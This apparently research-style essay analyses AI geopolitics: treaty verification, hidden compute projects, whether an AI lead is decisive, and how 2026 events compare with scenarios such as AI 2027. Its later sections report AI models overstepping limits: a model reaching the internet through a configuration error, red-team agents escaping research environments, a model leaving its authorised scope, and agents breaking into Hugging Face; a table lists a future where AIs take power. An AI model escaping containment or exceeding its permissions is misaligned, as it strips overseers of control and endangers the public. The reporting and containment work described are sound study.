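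Plan A estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, which would make money a smaller obstacle than secrecy. To rerun a job, inspectors' machines need the model and the data it worked on, so designers want to limit what those machines can send out. A limit of one kilobit per second would protect model weights much better than ideas. At that rate, copying a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would take about 250 years, while sending a page describing a new training method would take less than a minute.

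In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) propose that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies without waiting for the equipment. The inspectors would have read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of compute use. Most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of experiments, so much of the monitoring system exists. Inspectors could also examine the jobs that use the most compute, question staff and limit how long AI agents work on their own.

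This is the strongest case that verification could begin soon, but whole-lab inspection would require each government to show its rival almost everything. Choussat and Khoja answer that the secrets leak anyway, through job changes, cyberattacks and spies. That argument is good while security is poor, but if the United States secured its laboratories, as Harris and Harris recommend, inspection would reveal much more that its rival didn't already know.

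Choussat and Khoja also compare the inspectors to the Americans and Russians who counted warheads at each other's bases. Counting chips is similar, but deciding whether an experiment is safety research or a step towards a forbidden system takes expertise, and the people who know most about it work for the company under inspection.

### A covert project under a power station

Even perfect checks on declared chips would miss an undeclared project. In a side branch of Plan A, Kokotajlo's team imagines the Chinese Communist Party hiding a data centre beneath a hydroelectric power station and filling it with smuggled chips. The project has about as much computing power as 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which is 0.25% of the world's total of about 200 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2029.

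The team also estimated how much compute China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began a competent effort a year before the deal. The estimates range from 0.1% to 1.4% of world compute, with a middle estimate of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 0.75%.

These small shares of the world's compute would be large shares of China's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' share of the leading AI chips at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. If that share stayed the same, hiding 0.75% of the world's compute would mean hiding about 15% of China's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and those it can use remotely. China will have more by 2029, but a project of this size would still be noticeable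 in its accounts.

Electricity use is another clue. Including its share of the power for servers and cooling, an H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 500,000 of them would need about 700 megawatts. Newer chips would need less for the same work. A power station could supply this without long new transmission lines, which is presumably why the story puts the project under one. To stay below 100 megawatts per site, China would have to split the project among at least eight sites.

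Smuggled chips are the weakest part of the accounting. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimates that they provided between 1% and 40% of China's training capacity, with a median of 10%. The 500,000 chips in the story fall within the range that Scher and colleagues give for H100s already smuggled into China. Sales records can show that chips are missing, but not where they went. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting that suggests a Singaporean cloud company has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported from Nvidia. Joint control of chip sales should make new smuggling harder, but it would not locate chips that had already disappeared.

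### How long a hidden project would need

In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander says a project with 1.5% of the world's compute would take more than a decade. A rough calculation can test this figure.

Suppose that in 2029 the leading company is one year from superintelligence at full speed. It has 20% of the world's compute, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, and uses half of that for research, or 20 million H100-equivalents. A treaty then stops it. The hidden project starts with the same algorithms and uses all its chips for research. As in the earlier calculation for Plan A, ten times as much compute makes research either five or three times as fast.

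That time then has to be compared with the time to detection, for which there is no good estimate. A commenter on *AI 2040* put the chance that spies would uncover a hidden project at over 70%, but he was imagining a world that had already dismantled its chip factories. The table uses a 70% chance of detection over ten years, with the same chance each year.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of world compute | Years needed if tenfold compute means five times the speed | Chance of discovery first | Years needed if it means three times the speed | Chance of discovery first |
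| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 13.2 | 80% | 5.8 | 50% |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 6.1 | 52% | 3.4 | 34% |
| 3 million | 1.5% | 3.8 | 36% | 2.5 | 26% |

The last row is much less reassuring than Alexander's figure. If the one-year estimate instead assumes that all the world's research compute is pooled (about 100 million H100-equivalents), the same project needs 11.6 years at the higher speed-up and 5.3 at the lower. The result depends heavily on whether the one-year estimate assumes one company's research compute or the whole world's.

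In the earlier Plan A example, a 40% chance of destruction was enough to deter the more worried government, while the more confident one needed 60%. If discovery always led to destruction, only the smallest and slowest project in the table would be risky enough to deter both governments. The risks for the three projects in the bottom right (34%, 36% and 26%) would deter neither. However, the table gives every project the same yearly chance of discovery, even though a larger project would be easier to find.

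The same commenter understood that most AI chips fail after about five years of use, so the managers of the 13-year project would also have to replace their chips at least twice, from a supply that both governments were watching.

Better algorithms would help the hidden project much more. Scher and colleagues cite a rate at which they cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year. If that continued and every improvement reached the hidden site, 500,000 chips could do the work of 20 million after about 3.4 years, and the project could finish within four and a half years instead of 13. Plan A relies on extra compute for most of its progress because a hidden project can't copy it.

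Kokotajlo points out that anyone who fears a small hidden project has even more reason to fear the open ones. If half a million chips could produce superintelligence in two years, the largest companies could probably do it in a few months. That is a reason to want a treaty quickly, but it doesn't make the hidden project less dangerous once the open ones have stopped.

Replying to a commenter on *AI 2040*, one of the plan's authors argues that a secret AI project would matter more under a full halt than under Plan A, where everyone else would also have advanced AIs. The author imagines a hidden site with 100,000 chips in a world that has stopped AI development. By 2040 the site has improved its algorithms by a factor of ten to 100 and is a few years from automating AI research. The commenter replied that a secret superintelligence would also have less to work with in a world with few robots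 and little compute, and that any attempt to build an army of drones would be visible.

### Who decides what the evidence means

Monitoring equipment might show that a data centre used 3% more power than its declared work required. Someone would still have to decide whether the cause was a faulty meter or a secret training run. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that any such system requires each government to trust the inspectors, the standards of evidence, whoever settles disputes, and the other government's first declaration of its chips.

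The people who judge the evidence also have interests. Presidents have a reason to accept an innocent explanation if they have staked their reputations on a treaty, and to reject it if they want to leave. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that inspectors had not found and that turned out not to exist. Plan A's appendix on how the deal might fail includes stories in which the monitors work but officials explain the warnings away. Regulators defer to the companies they oversee, and leaders approve unsafe systems because they want to believe their project is succeeding.

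Kokotajlo proposes that companies publish logs of their research as it happens, so that rival companies, academics and other governments could raise the alarm at once. Because these groups have different interests, an obvious violation would be hard to cover up. Monthly inspections, by contrast, leave a company free to cheat between visits, and a few officials may mistake dangerous training for harmless research.

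Regulators could be slow to act on an ambiguous sign of cheating. A commenter on *AI 2040* imagines an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset, after which academics feel that its model has become subtly smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle. By the time it has spoken to India, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the method. Two months later, tests suggest that the new models may be more inclined to scheme against their users, and the president has to decide whether to threaten other countries based on those results.

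Governments could reduce disputes by agreeing beforehand how to respond to particular measurements. Such rules would suit a count of chips or a limit on the size of a training run, but they would be much harder to write for a new algorithm, because nobody knows in advance what it will look like or how much it will matter.

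## Whether a lead would be decisive, and for whom

A hidden project or a missed breakthrough matters only as much as the lead it would bring. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, defines the "dominance doctrine" as the view that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming strategic superiority. Most race scenarios assume this, and in several a lead of months would be enough.

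The doctrine combines four claims: automated research widens the lead, the leader turns its better AI into usable military power, the rival cannot copy or disrupt the project in time, and the rival's nuclear weapons do not cancel the advantage. A government that gives each claim a 90% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give all four together a 66% chance. At 70% per claim, the combined chance is 24%.

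That difference can change the game. In the earlier example, winning was worth 10, losing −10 and a disaster −100. Suppose that a lead that isn't decisive is worth nothing to either side. With a 5% risk of disaster, racing alone beats joint restraint only if the lead has more than a 53% chance of being decisive. A government that puts each step at 90% is then in a prisoner's dilemma, while one that puts each step at 70% is in an assurance game. (Even an indecisive lead has some commercial value, so the real temptation to race would be a little stronger.)

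### Does faster research widen the lead?

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI does most AI research, the best AI also produces the fastest improvements, so the leader's advantage can only grow.

A lead that stays the same length in months can still grow in capability. At the research speed that *AI 2027* gives its leading company in August 2027, two months are worth about four years of ordinary progress. But if progress then slows, a rival two months behind reaches the same level two months later, so a leader would have to use a short lead while progress was still fast. A rival that steals or copies the leader's work can also improve faster than its own AI would allow, so it is too strong to say that a lead "can only grow".

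Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, tests the claim with a model of two economic blocs, one of which has a head start of three to 24 months. The model tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in hardware. Imitation tends to close each gap, but the gaps also feed one another. Better AI spreads faster through the economy, wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and the extra income buys hardware. When hardware is plentiful, the lead can grow even without an intelligence explosion if

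*(effect of use on quality) × (effect of quality on use) > (closing rate of the quality gap) × (closing rate of the use gap)*

If imitation closes each gap at 20% a year, the right side is 0.04, so two effects of just over 0.2 are enough.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, choosing the parameters at random from wide ranges. The blocs converged in about 21% of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96% of those runs involved AI progress that speeds itself up. A longer head start affected the size of the gap after 20 years but hardly affected whether the gap grew.

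These shares are not probabilities. Sytsma varied the quality gap's own growth rate evenly from −0.3 to 0.5 a year, so in about five-eighths of the runs the gap was already growing by itself. The blocs must have converged in somewhat more than half of the other runs. The model also leaves out loss of control. Even with an intelligence explosion, the hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to appear. A smaller gap might matter sooner, but the result gives little support to the idea that a lead of a few months would quickly settle the contest.

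### Does better AI become military power?

In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes argues that building AGI would not automatically bring dominance. A state would have to apply it to particular tasks more cheaply than it could do them by other means. That might sometimes be unworkable. He lists five ways AGI could shift power between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over the global information environment, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and the political effects that follow. The last two could weaken the state that built the AGI.

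Physical production is another obstacle. Sytsma estimates that a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre 1.25 to 5.5 years. A six-month lead would end before the first new factory opened, unless the AI made construction much faster.

Cyberattacks need no new factories, so they offer the best case for a quick conversion. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes two futures that favour the United States. In one, AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, and the government takes direct control of its development. Other countries are more than a year behind in building AGI and several years behind in applying it. In the other, defence keeps pace with attack, and the military balance changes slowly. The second step therefore depends on whether AI favours attack, a question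 Jervis also asked about earlier weapons.

### Could the rival copy or disrupt the project?

Pavel and colleagues admit that staying in front may not be necessary. A country that follows quickly might get most of the benefits, although one without enough compute might never catch up. Both could be partly true of China. Kokotajlo estimates that China is only about six months behind, despite its small share of the leading AI chips. So following has worked fairly well, but if China copied an American AGI, it could run far fewer instances of it than the United States could.

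American strategists disagree about how easily AI breakthroughs can be copied. The Kritik Bakış essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* points out that those who put frontier research first expect breakthroughs to compound and be hard to replicate, while those who want to spread American systems abroad often expect the opposite. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, which makes sense only if copying it would still help.

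Disruption may have to come early. Sytsma simulated a package of measures to hold back the leader's research and hardware, starting once the leader's income was five times the follower's. The strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the extreme cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% of those with one. Starting earlier raised the 12% to about 25%. A government that believed these results would have a reason to act before it had good evidence, when false alarms are most likely.

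In Mushroom Cloud Computing, a future imagined by Pavel and colleagues, China fears that the American lead will leave it permanently weaker and might respond by threatening Taiwan, much as economic pressure helped push Japan towards attacking Pearl Harbor. The researchers note that belief in AGI's strategic value could cause the conflict even if AGI proved less capable than expected.

### Would nuclear weapons cancel the lead?

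The fourth step is the hardest to defend if the lead is a matter of months. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to find submarines and stop missiles, while James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that any country could rely on a strike that depended on these abilities. The leading country would need near-perfect success, because if a rival had 500 warheads and 99% of them were stopped, five would still arrive.

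A leader could instead outgrow its rival without attacking it. Nuclear weapons deter an invasion, but they don't stop another economy from becoming 100 times as large. That economy could eventually afford defences larger than any country can build now. But the rival would have years to enlarge its arsenal or seek a bargain, and it could still destroy the leader's cities until the defences worked. Sytsma takes no position on whether economic dominance would lead to military dominance.

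### Choices before and after AGI

CNAS divides the competition into four phases. The choices and games in this table are inferences from the arguments above.

| Phase | Main choice | Game it most resembles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both states pursue AGI | Whether to race or agree on limits | Prisoner's dilemma or assurance |
| One state is close to AGI | Whether the leader finishes and whether the rival attacks | Chicken |
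| Only one state has AGI | Whether the leader offers terms and whether the rival submits, copies or resists | Deadlock for the leader if its advantage is decisive |
| Both states have AGI | Whether to limit its military use and its spread | Repeated prisoner's dilemma, if neither can disarm the other |

Stokes warns that the phases might be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or unobserved. Two governments could then disagree about which phase they were in. If Chinese leaders thought the United States was about to reach AGI while American leaders thought both countries were years away, China might threaten an attack that the United States did not expect.

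CNAS also recommends that American officials use a scenario exercise to rehearse when and how they might intervene to keep China from reaching AGI. An attack at that stage would risk nuclear war to prevent Chinese dominance that, on Stokes's own argument, might never follow. An exercise could expose that problem, provided the players were free to decide against intervening.

### Futures without a single winner

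Pavel and colleagues developed their eight futures from published work and 26 interviews. They chose the futures for their potential impact and do not offer them as forecasts.

| Future | Who develops AGI | Who gains power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several countries | The United States and its allies |
| Cold War 2 | The United States and China, at a similar level | China, relative to today, as the American edge disappears |
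| The Wild Frontier | Many states, companies and other groups | Groups outside government |
| The Corked Bottle | Nobody openly, because of a treaty | Nobody clearly |
| The New '90s | American companies working with the government | The United States |
| Authoritarian Advantage | China leads in putting it to use | China |
| The AGI Coup | A few companies | The AIs themselves |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | Conflict halts development | Nobody |

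Cost accounts for much of the difference between Cold War 2 and The Wild Frontier. If AGI stays expensive, only large companies and states can build it, and the United States and China end up in a tense balance. If it becomes cheap, criminals and political radicals can use it too, and both governments lose power. A race between the two countries could make The Wild Frontier more likely if it produced cheaper methods that others then copied.

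In The Corked Bottle, a serious AI accident leads to a treaty, but the United States and China both secretly continue developing AI. Pavel and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma, and their description supports the label, because both countries cheat for advantage while fearing the AI they might build. But inspections are patchy, and each country also suspects the other. If suspicion were the main cause of the cheating, the story could also fit an assurance game, and better inspections might save the treaty.

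### What China is racing for

The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (September 2025) reported that most influential Chinese policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent and that China's leaders had not made it a national target. More recent accounts mostly agree. According to High Capacity's *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), technology executives talk openly about AGI, but policymakers do not seem focused on a race to it. Participants in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy* broadly agreed that the national AI plan emphasises using AI in factories, hospitals and finance.

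Kyle Chan finds in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that Chinese companies compete on efficiency, adoption and building AI into physical products. He names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions who do talk about AGI. By his count in March 2026, the four largest American cloud companies had announced $650 billion in AI spending for the year. Chinese local governments back more practical projects. The city of Liuzhou, for example, invested 200 million yuan in the robot maker UBTECH to bring the company's robots into local car supply chains, according to Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute.

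China's reasons for these priorities are harder to establish. American Affairs suggests that the state sincerely believes most of AI's benefits will come from wide use. Chan also points to constraints on the industry. The spending figures and China's small share of chips can't show which explanation is right, because a country that wanted AGI but lacked chips would also stress efficiency. A larger supply of chips could lead China to pursue AGI if chips are the main constraint, but if the main reason is conviction, Beijing would have to change its mind about the technology.

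CNAS's August 2026 assessment, the latest of these, finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that it does not guide Chinese developers as it does those in Silicon Valley and may never do so. The evidence therefore does not support treating China as committed to a race for AGI, but a plan that assumes China is indifferent to AGI could soon be out of date.

Wide adoption might also leave China better placed if AGI arrived, because its companies would already know how to use AI. In Authoritarian Advantage, China wins influence through commercial use and surveillance exports. Sytsma's simulations only weakly support this route to dominance, since learning from wide use was the main driver in just two of about 2,000 extreme cases.

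### If only one side thinks it is racing

Suppose China values winning at only 2 and losing at −2, with the same 5% risk of disaster as before. Racing alone is worth −3.1 to China and joint restraint 0, so it would hold back if the United States did. If the United States races, China gets −5 by joining and −6.9 by staying out, so it joins only if racing costs it less than the difference of 1.9. At a higher cost, China holds back whether or not the United States races, which is harmony.

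Suppose Washington wrongly believes this China is racing. If the United States has prisoner's dilemma preferences, it wants to race even against a rival that has stopped, so correcting the mistake changes nothing. If it has assurance game preferences, it races only because of the mistake. In the earlier example with a 15% risk of disaster, it then gets −6.5 from racing alone when it could have had 0.

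The American race could also make the mistaken belief true, because Beijing could conclude from it that AGI is worth more than it had thought. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces how American policymakers came to assume that China would gain "unspecified advantages" from reaching AGI first. If those advantages were specified, Washington could check whether China was seeking them.

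### Companies, allies and middle powers

Root's and Sytsma's models each have two players, but Ferguson (2026) describes two races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers. A president who wants restraint has to win over or overrule the companies, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI balance of power* notes that most knowledge of the models' strengths and weaknesses lies with the laboratories. The United States could therefore race even if its government preferred joint restraint, because the government could not control, or even judge, what the companies were doing.

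Extra players also make assurance harder. In the same 15% example, a state should hold back if it is at least 57% sure that its rival will. If it has six rivals, each independently 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all six do is only 53%, and one racer would be enough to spoil the agreement. The calculation exaggerates the problem if some of the six are too far behind to win, or if they would all follow the leading country.

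Allies can affect the length of the lead. Pavel and colleagues point out that the United States does not control the chip supply chain alone and needs its allies' help to keep chips from its rivals. A Forethought essay urges middle powers such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to use this dependence as leverage. It predicts that, by default, superintelligence built in the United States would leave them far behind, with the United States perhaps producing 99% of world output.

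On the forum LessWrong, eva b describes a "Vassal's Wager", in which such countries ally with a superpower and hope that it will respect their sovereignty after it wins. They would also have to hope that it kept its AI under control. In *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) warn that AGI could intensify coercion between states, which would make the wager worse.

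The group behind that post proposes a binding agreement among middle powers to prevent superintelligence, without waiting for either superpower to cooperate. The coalition would be a third player that could change the superpowers' payoffs, for example by withholding chip-making equipment from any country that raced. Forethought would instead have the same countries use that leverage to help the United States beat China. A coalition that included only some of the suppliers would be weak, because Washington could offer the others a better deal. The leverage would also shrink once a superpower could make its own chips and chip-making equipment, so the middle powers would have to use it while both superpowers still needed them.

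## How the scenarios' transitions compare with events so far

Most published scenarios are chains of transitions from one stage to the next, and any transition can fail to happen. If a scenario has six transitions, each 70% likely given the earlier ones, the chance that all six happen is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. On average, it would match events for about two transitions before diverging. A detailed scenario can seem more probable than it is, because people often judge a detailed story more likely than a more general one that includes it. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy.

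A scenario with a 12% chance of coming true can still be useful. The chance that its first two steps both happen is 49%, which is high enough to justify preparing for them whatever happens later. If both happen, the chance of the whole scenario rises to 24%. Scenarios also share steps. AIs take over AI research in *AI 2027*, Aschenbrenner's essays and Plan A, so evidence about that step is relevant to all three.

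An event that matches one scenario counts against another only if it was less likely under the other:

*new odds = old odds × (chance of the event under scenario A / chance under scenario B)*

Much of what governments and companies did in 2026 is only weak evidence for one scenario over another, because it was fairly likely under both. If an event had an 80% chance under one scenario and a 60% chance under another, its happening shifts even odds between them to only 4 to 3. If the chances were 80% and 20%, the odds would shift to 4 to 1.

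### Automated AI research

The AI Futures Project graded its own forecast and found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. It later revised the figure to closer to 75%. In the story, the committee votes in October 2027, 30 months after publication. At 75% of the forecast pace, the vote would come after 40 months, in August 2028, and at 65% it would come after 46 months, in February 2029.

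A constant percentage is a crude correction, because research in the scenario speeds up as AIs take it over. If that feedback is weaker than Kokotajlo and his co-authors assumed, the later stages will be delayed much more than the earlier ones.

The laboratories' own figures show AIs doing far more of the work than a year earlier. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings. OpenAI announced the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set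 the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security.

Leading 26% of the work would not by itself make research much faster. If Claude finished its share instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. A tenfold speed-up, which OpenBrain has in June 2027, would require AIs to take over 90% of the work on the same assumption. (This leaves out any help Claude gives with work that people lead, and experiments that nobody would otherwise have run.)

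Some direct evidence also counts against a self-sustaining acceleration. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, but the rate has since stayed fairly steady, at roughly 14 to 16 points a year. A new training method could cause a single increase like that. If AI progress were speeding up further research, the rate should keep rising, unless each further gain was also getting harder to find. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on unpublished research questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists who had written the original papers rejected both results. This is only two cases, but they suggest that judgement is lagging behind coding.

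Anthropic's announcement on 30 November is harder to classify. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. It is a real research result, but because it is in cryptography, it provides little evidence of how fast AI is improving AI.

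All this fits *AI 2027* on a slower timetable and Mazarr's expectation of many small steps about equally well. If AIs came to lead most research, a sharp rise in the rate of progress would favour *AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner, while a steady rate would favour Mazarr.

Political events have not followed the timetable in *AI 2027*. At 75% of the story's pace, December 2026 corresponds to about July 2026 in the story, when China is nationalising its AI research. In reality, Chinese companies still compete with one another. The US government has also set up a senior body on AI and opened talks with China, steps that resemble events in the second half of 2027 in the story.

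### State control

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary, though Trump calls it morally binding. The vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). The signatories promised internal controls, teams to run them, outside auditors and an independent committee to supervise those teams, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

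The White House announced the first deadlines two months later, after a meeting on 3 December. It said that the companies had agreed to form their teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they "will aim" to have their board committees meet by that January date too.

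In October Trump also created the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It coordinates the government's AI work but will not be a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, Gold reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). That started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. At its first meeting, the task force commissioned a report on AI risk and did not discuss new laws, Stan wrote in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). One vice-chair is building a system for laboratories to report breaches and other incidents.

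| | Aschenbrenner's national project | The accord and the task force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who builds the AI | One merged laboratory | Competing companies |
| Who is in command | Officials, through a single chain of command | Each company, with a board committee reviewing compliance |
| Who protects the model weights | The government, at a secure site | The companies |
| Who can stop a training run | The government | The companies |
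| Role of Congress | Pays, and confirms key officials | None |

Aschenbrenner expected a frightening demonstration of AI hacking to lead to a government takeover. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the government responded with a voluntary accord and a task force. This counts against his proposed mechanism, though the attack may not have been frightening enough, and his forecast runs to 2028. The government's response fits *AI 2027* better, since the government in that story tightens its supervision of OpenBrain but leaves it in private hands. It fits at least as well with Kokotajlo's Plan D, in which the United States simply races.

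Some of the security improvements expected from a national project have also happened without one. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). These measures may not be enough to stop an attack by a state. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says it is entirely possible that China is already stealing American model weights, but he offers no confirmed case.

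Clayton's public statements leave the administration's game uncertain. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he told CNBC it would be unsound to let other countries develop superintelligence while the United States backed away. That answers the second of the three questions, since he would race if China raced, but not what he would do if China verifiably stopped. He has rejected a pause, but he described one in which other countries carried on.

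Binding rules may come from Congress instead. In the November midterm elections the Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, by Wiblin's count. He thinks an AI bill could get the 60 Senate votes it needs to overcome a filibuster, but Trump opposes binding regulation and could veto it. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even a united Democratic party would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as securing model weights and stopping chip smuggling, have a better chance. If Congress passed those first, it would match the order Kokotajlo now prefers for Plan A, with domestic rules before a deal with China. The same measures would also suit a government that only wanted to protect its lead.

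### Restraint among rival companies

In the wargames that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied, technology companies generally raced each other. In 2026 the real ones did so with interruptions.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. It resumed training on 1 October (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI was also shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's November delay, which UA.News details, affects pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model.

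| 2026 | What the company held back | Reason | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August | OpenAI: some training of models meant for release | Stronger safeguards after the Hugging Face attack | Two weeks |
| August | Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Work on alignment and security | Several weeks for the training environments |
| September | OpenAI: training of its most capable models | A model had reached the internet | 11 days |
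| September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | October release shelved |
| November | Anthropic: pre-training of its next flagship model | A higher standard of safety, with no incident | At least six weeks |

Conditional cooperation means holding back because others do, and only as long as they do. None of the reasons in the table concerns a rival. A company that can't contain its own model has reason to stop regardless of what its competitors do, which is closer to a harmony game than to an assurance game. Anthropic says it will extend its delay beyond January if its own security work isn't far enough along. Extending the delay because OpenAI had matched it, or cutting it short because OpenAI had not, would be much better evidence of conditional cooperation.

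The pauses also caused fairly small delays. Six weeks is nearly a quarter of the six-month lead over China that Kokotajlo credits to the United States, but Anthropic kept smaller research projects going, which will make up some of the lost time. No one yet knows how a company would behave if restraint meant falling behind permanently.

OpenAI's September pause could fit either ending of *AI 2027*. OpenAI assigned teams of agents to escape from its research environments, and they reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. The company then patched the flaws and tightened its monitoring. These changes make a model easier to contain without changing what it tries to do, so they resemble the quick fixes in the race ending more than the replacement of Agent-4 in the slowdown ending. Shelving a finished product, however, is closer to the slowdown ending.

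The calls for pacing are closer to conditional cooperation. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

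One company makes a promise and a rival matches it within hours, as we would expect at the start of an assurance game. But embedded evaluators only monitor a company and do not slow it down. They would become useful later if they reassured each company that the others were holding back.

By 30 November Amodei had proposed, in a second essay, that Congress require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested giving the government power to block training runs and releases. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote, as quoted by Ya Libnan. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, with companies proving their safeguards before passing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed a call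 by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

Amodei's turn to the law suggests that he expects at least one company to keep racing if the rules are voluntary. That would happen if some companies had prisoner's dilemma preferences, or if all of them preferred joint restraint but doubted each other. The waiting period is also a reason a purely American rule might not last. Two or three waits of that length would use up six months if Chinese developers kept going at full speed, although they might slow down too if they depend on American advances.

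David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford. A leading company might want such rules even if it didn't fear its own models. Calls for regulation are therefore weaker evidence of fear than delays, which hurt the company that makes them. Anthropic had just raised $81.3 billion in a share sale, which may have made the latest delay easier to bear.

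Unlike Washington and Beijing, American companies have a government above them that could enforce an agreement, and they have no missiles to fire at each other's data centres. If companies with those advantages still need a law to restrain them, states should find restraint harder.

The same legal system can also penalize companies for agreeing to slow down. On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that such an agreement had reduced the value of what customers paid for. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements, as Stan explained in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety discussions, while Altman had said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. If two governments agreed to slow down, neither would face such a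 suit from the other's citizens.

The AI Futures Project's variant with three American companies fits this record better than its original story, because in the variant accidents alarm the public before any AI has taken control. But the variant appeared in 2026, when several companies were already competing for the lead, so it deserves less credit for depicting that competition than a 2025 forecast would.

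### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and then Shenzhen. The first two meetings produced trade arrangements and an agreement to improve communication about AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In September the two governments announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

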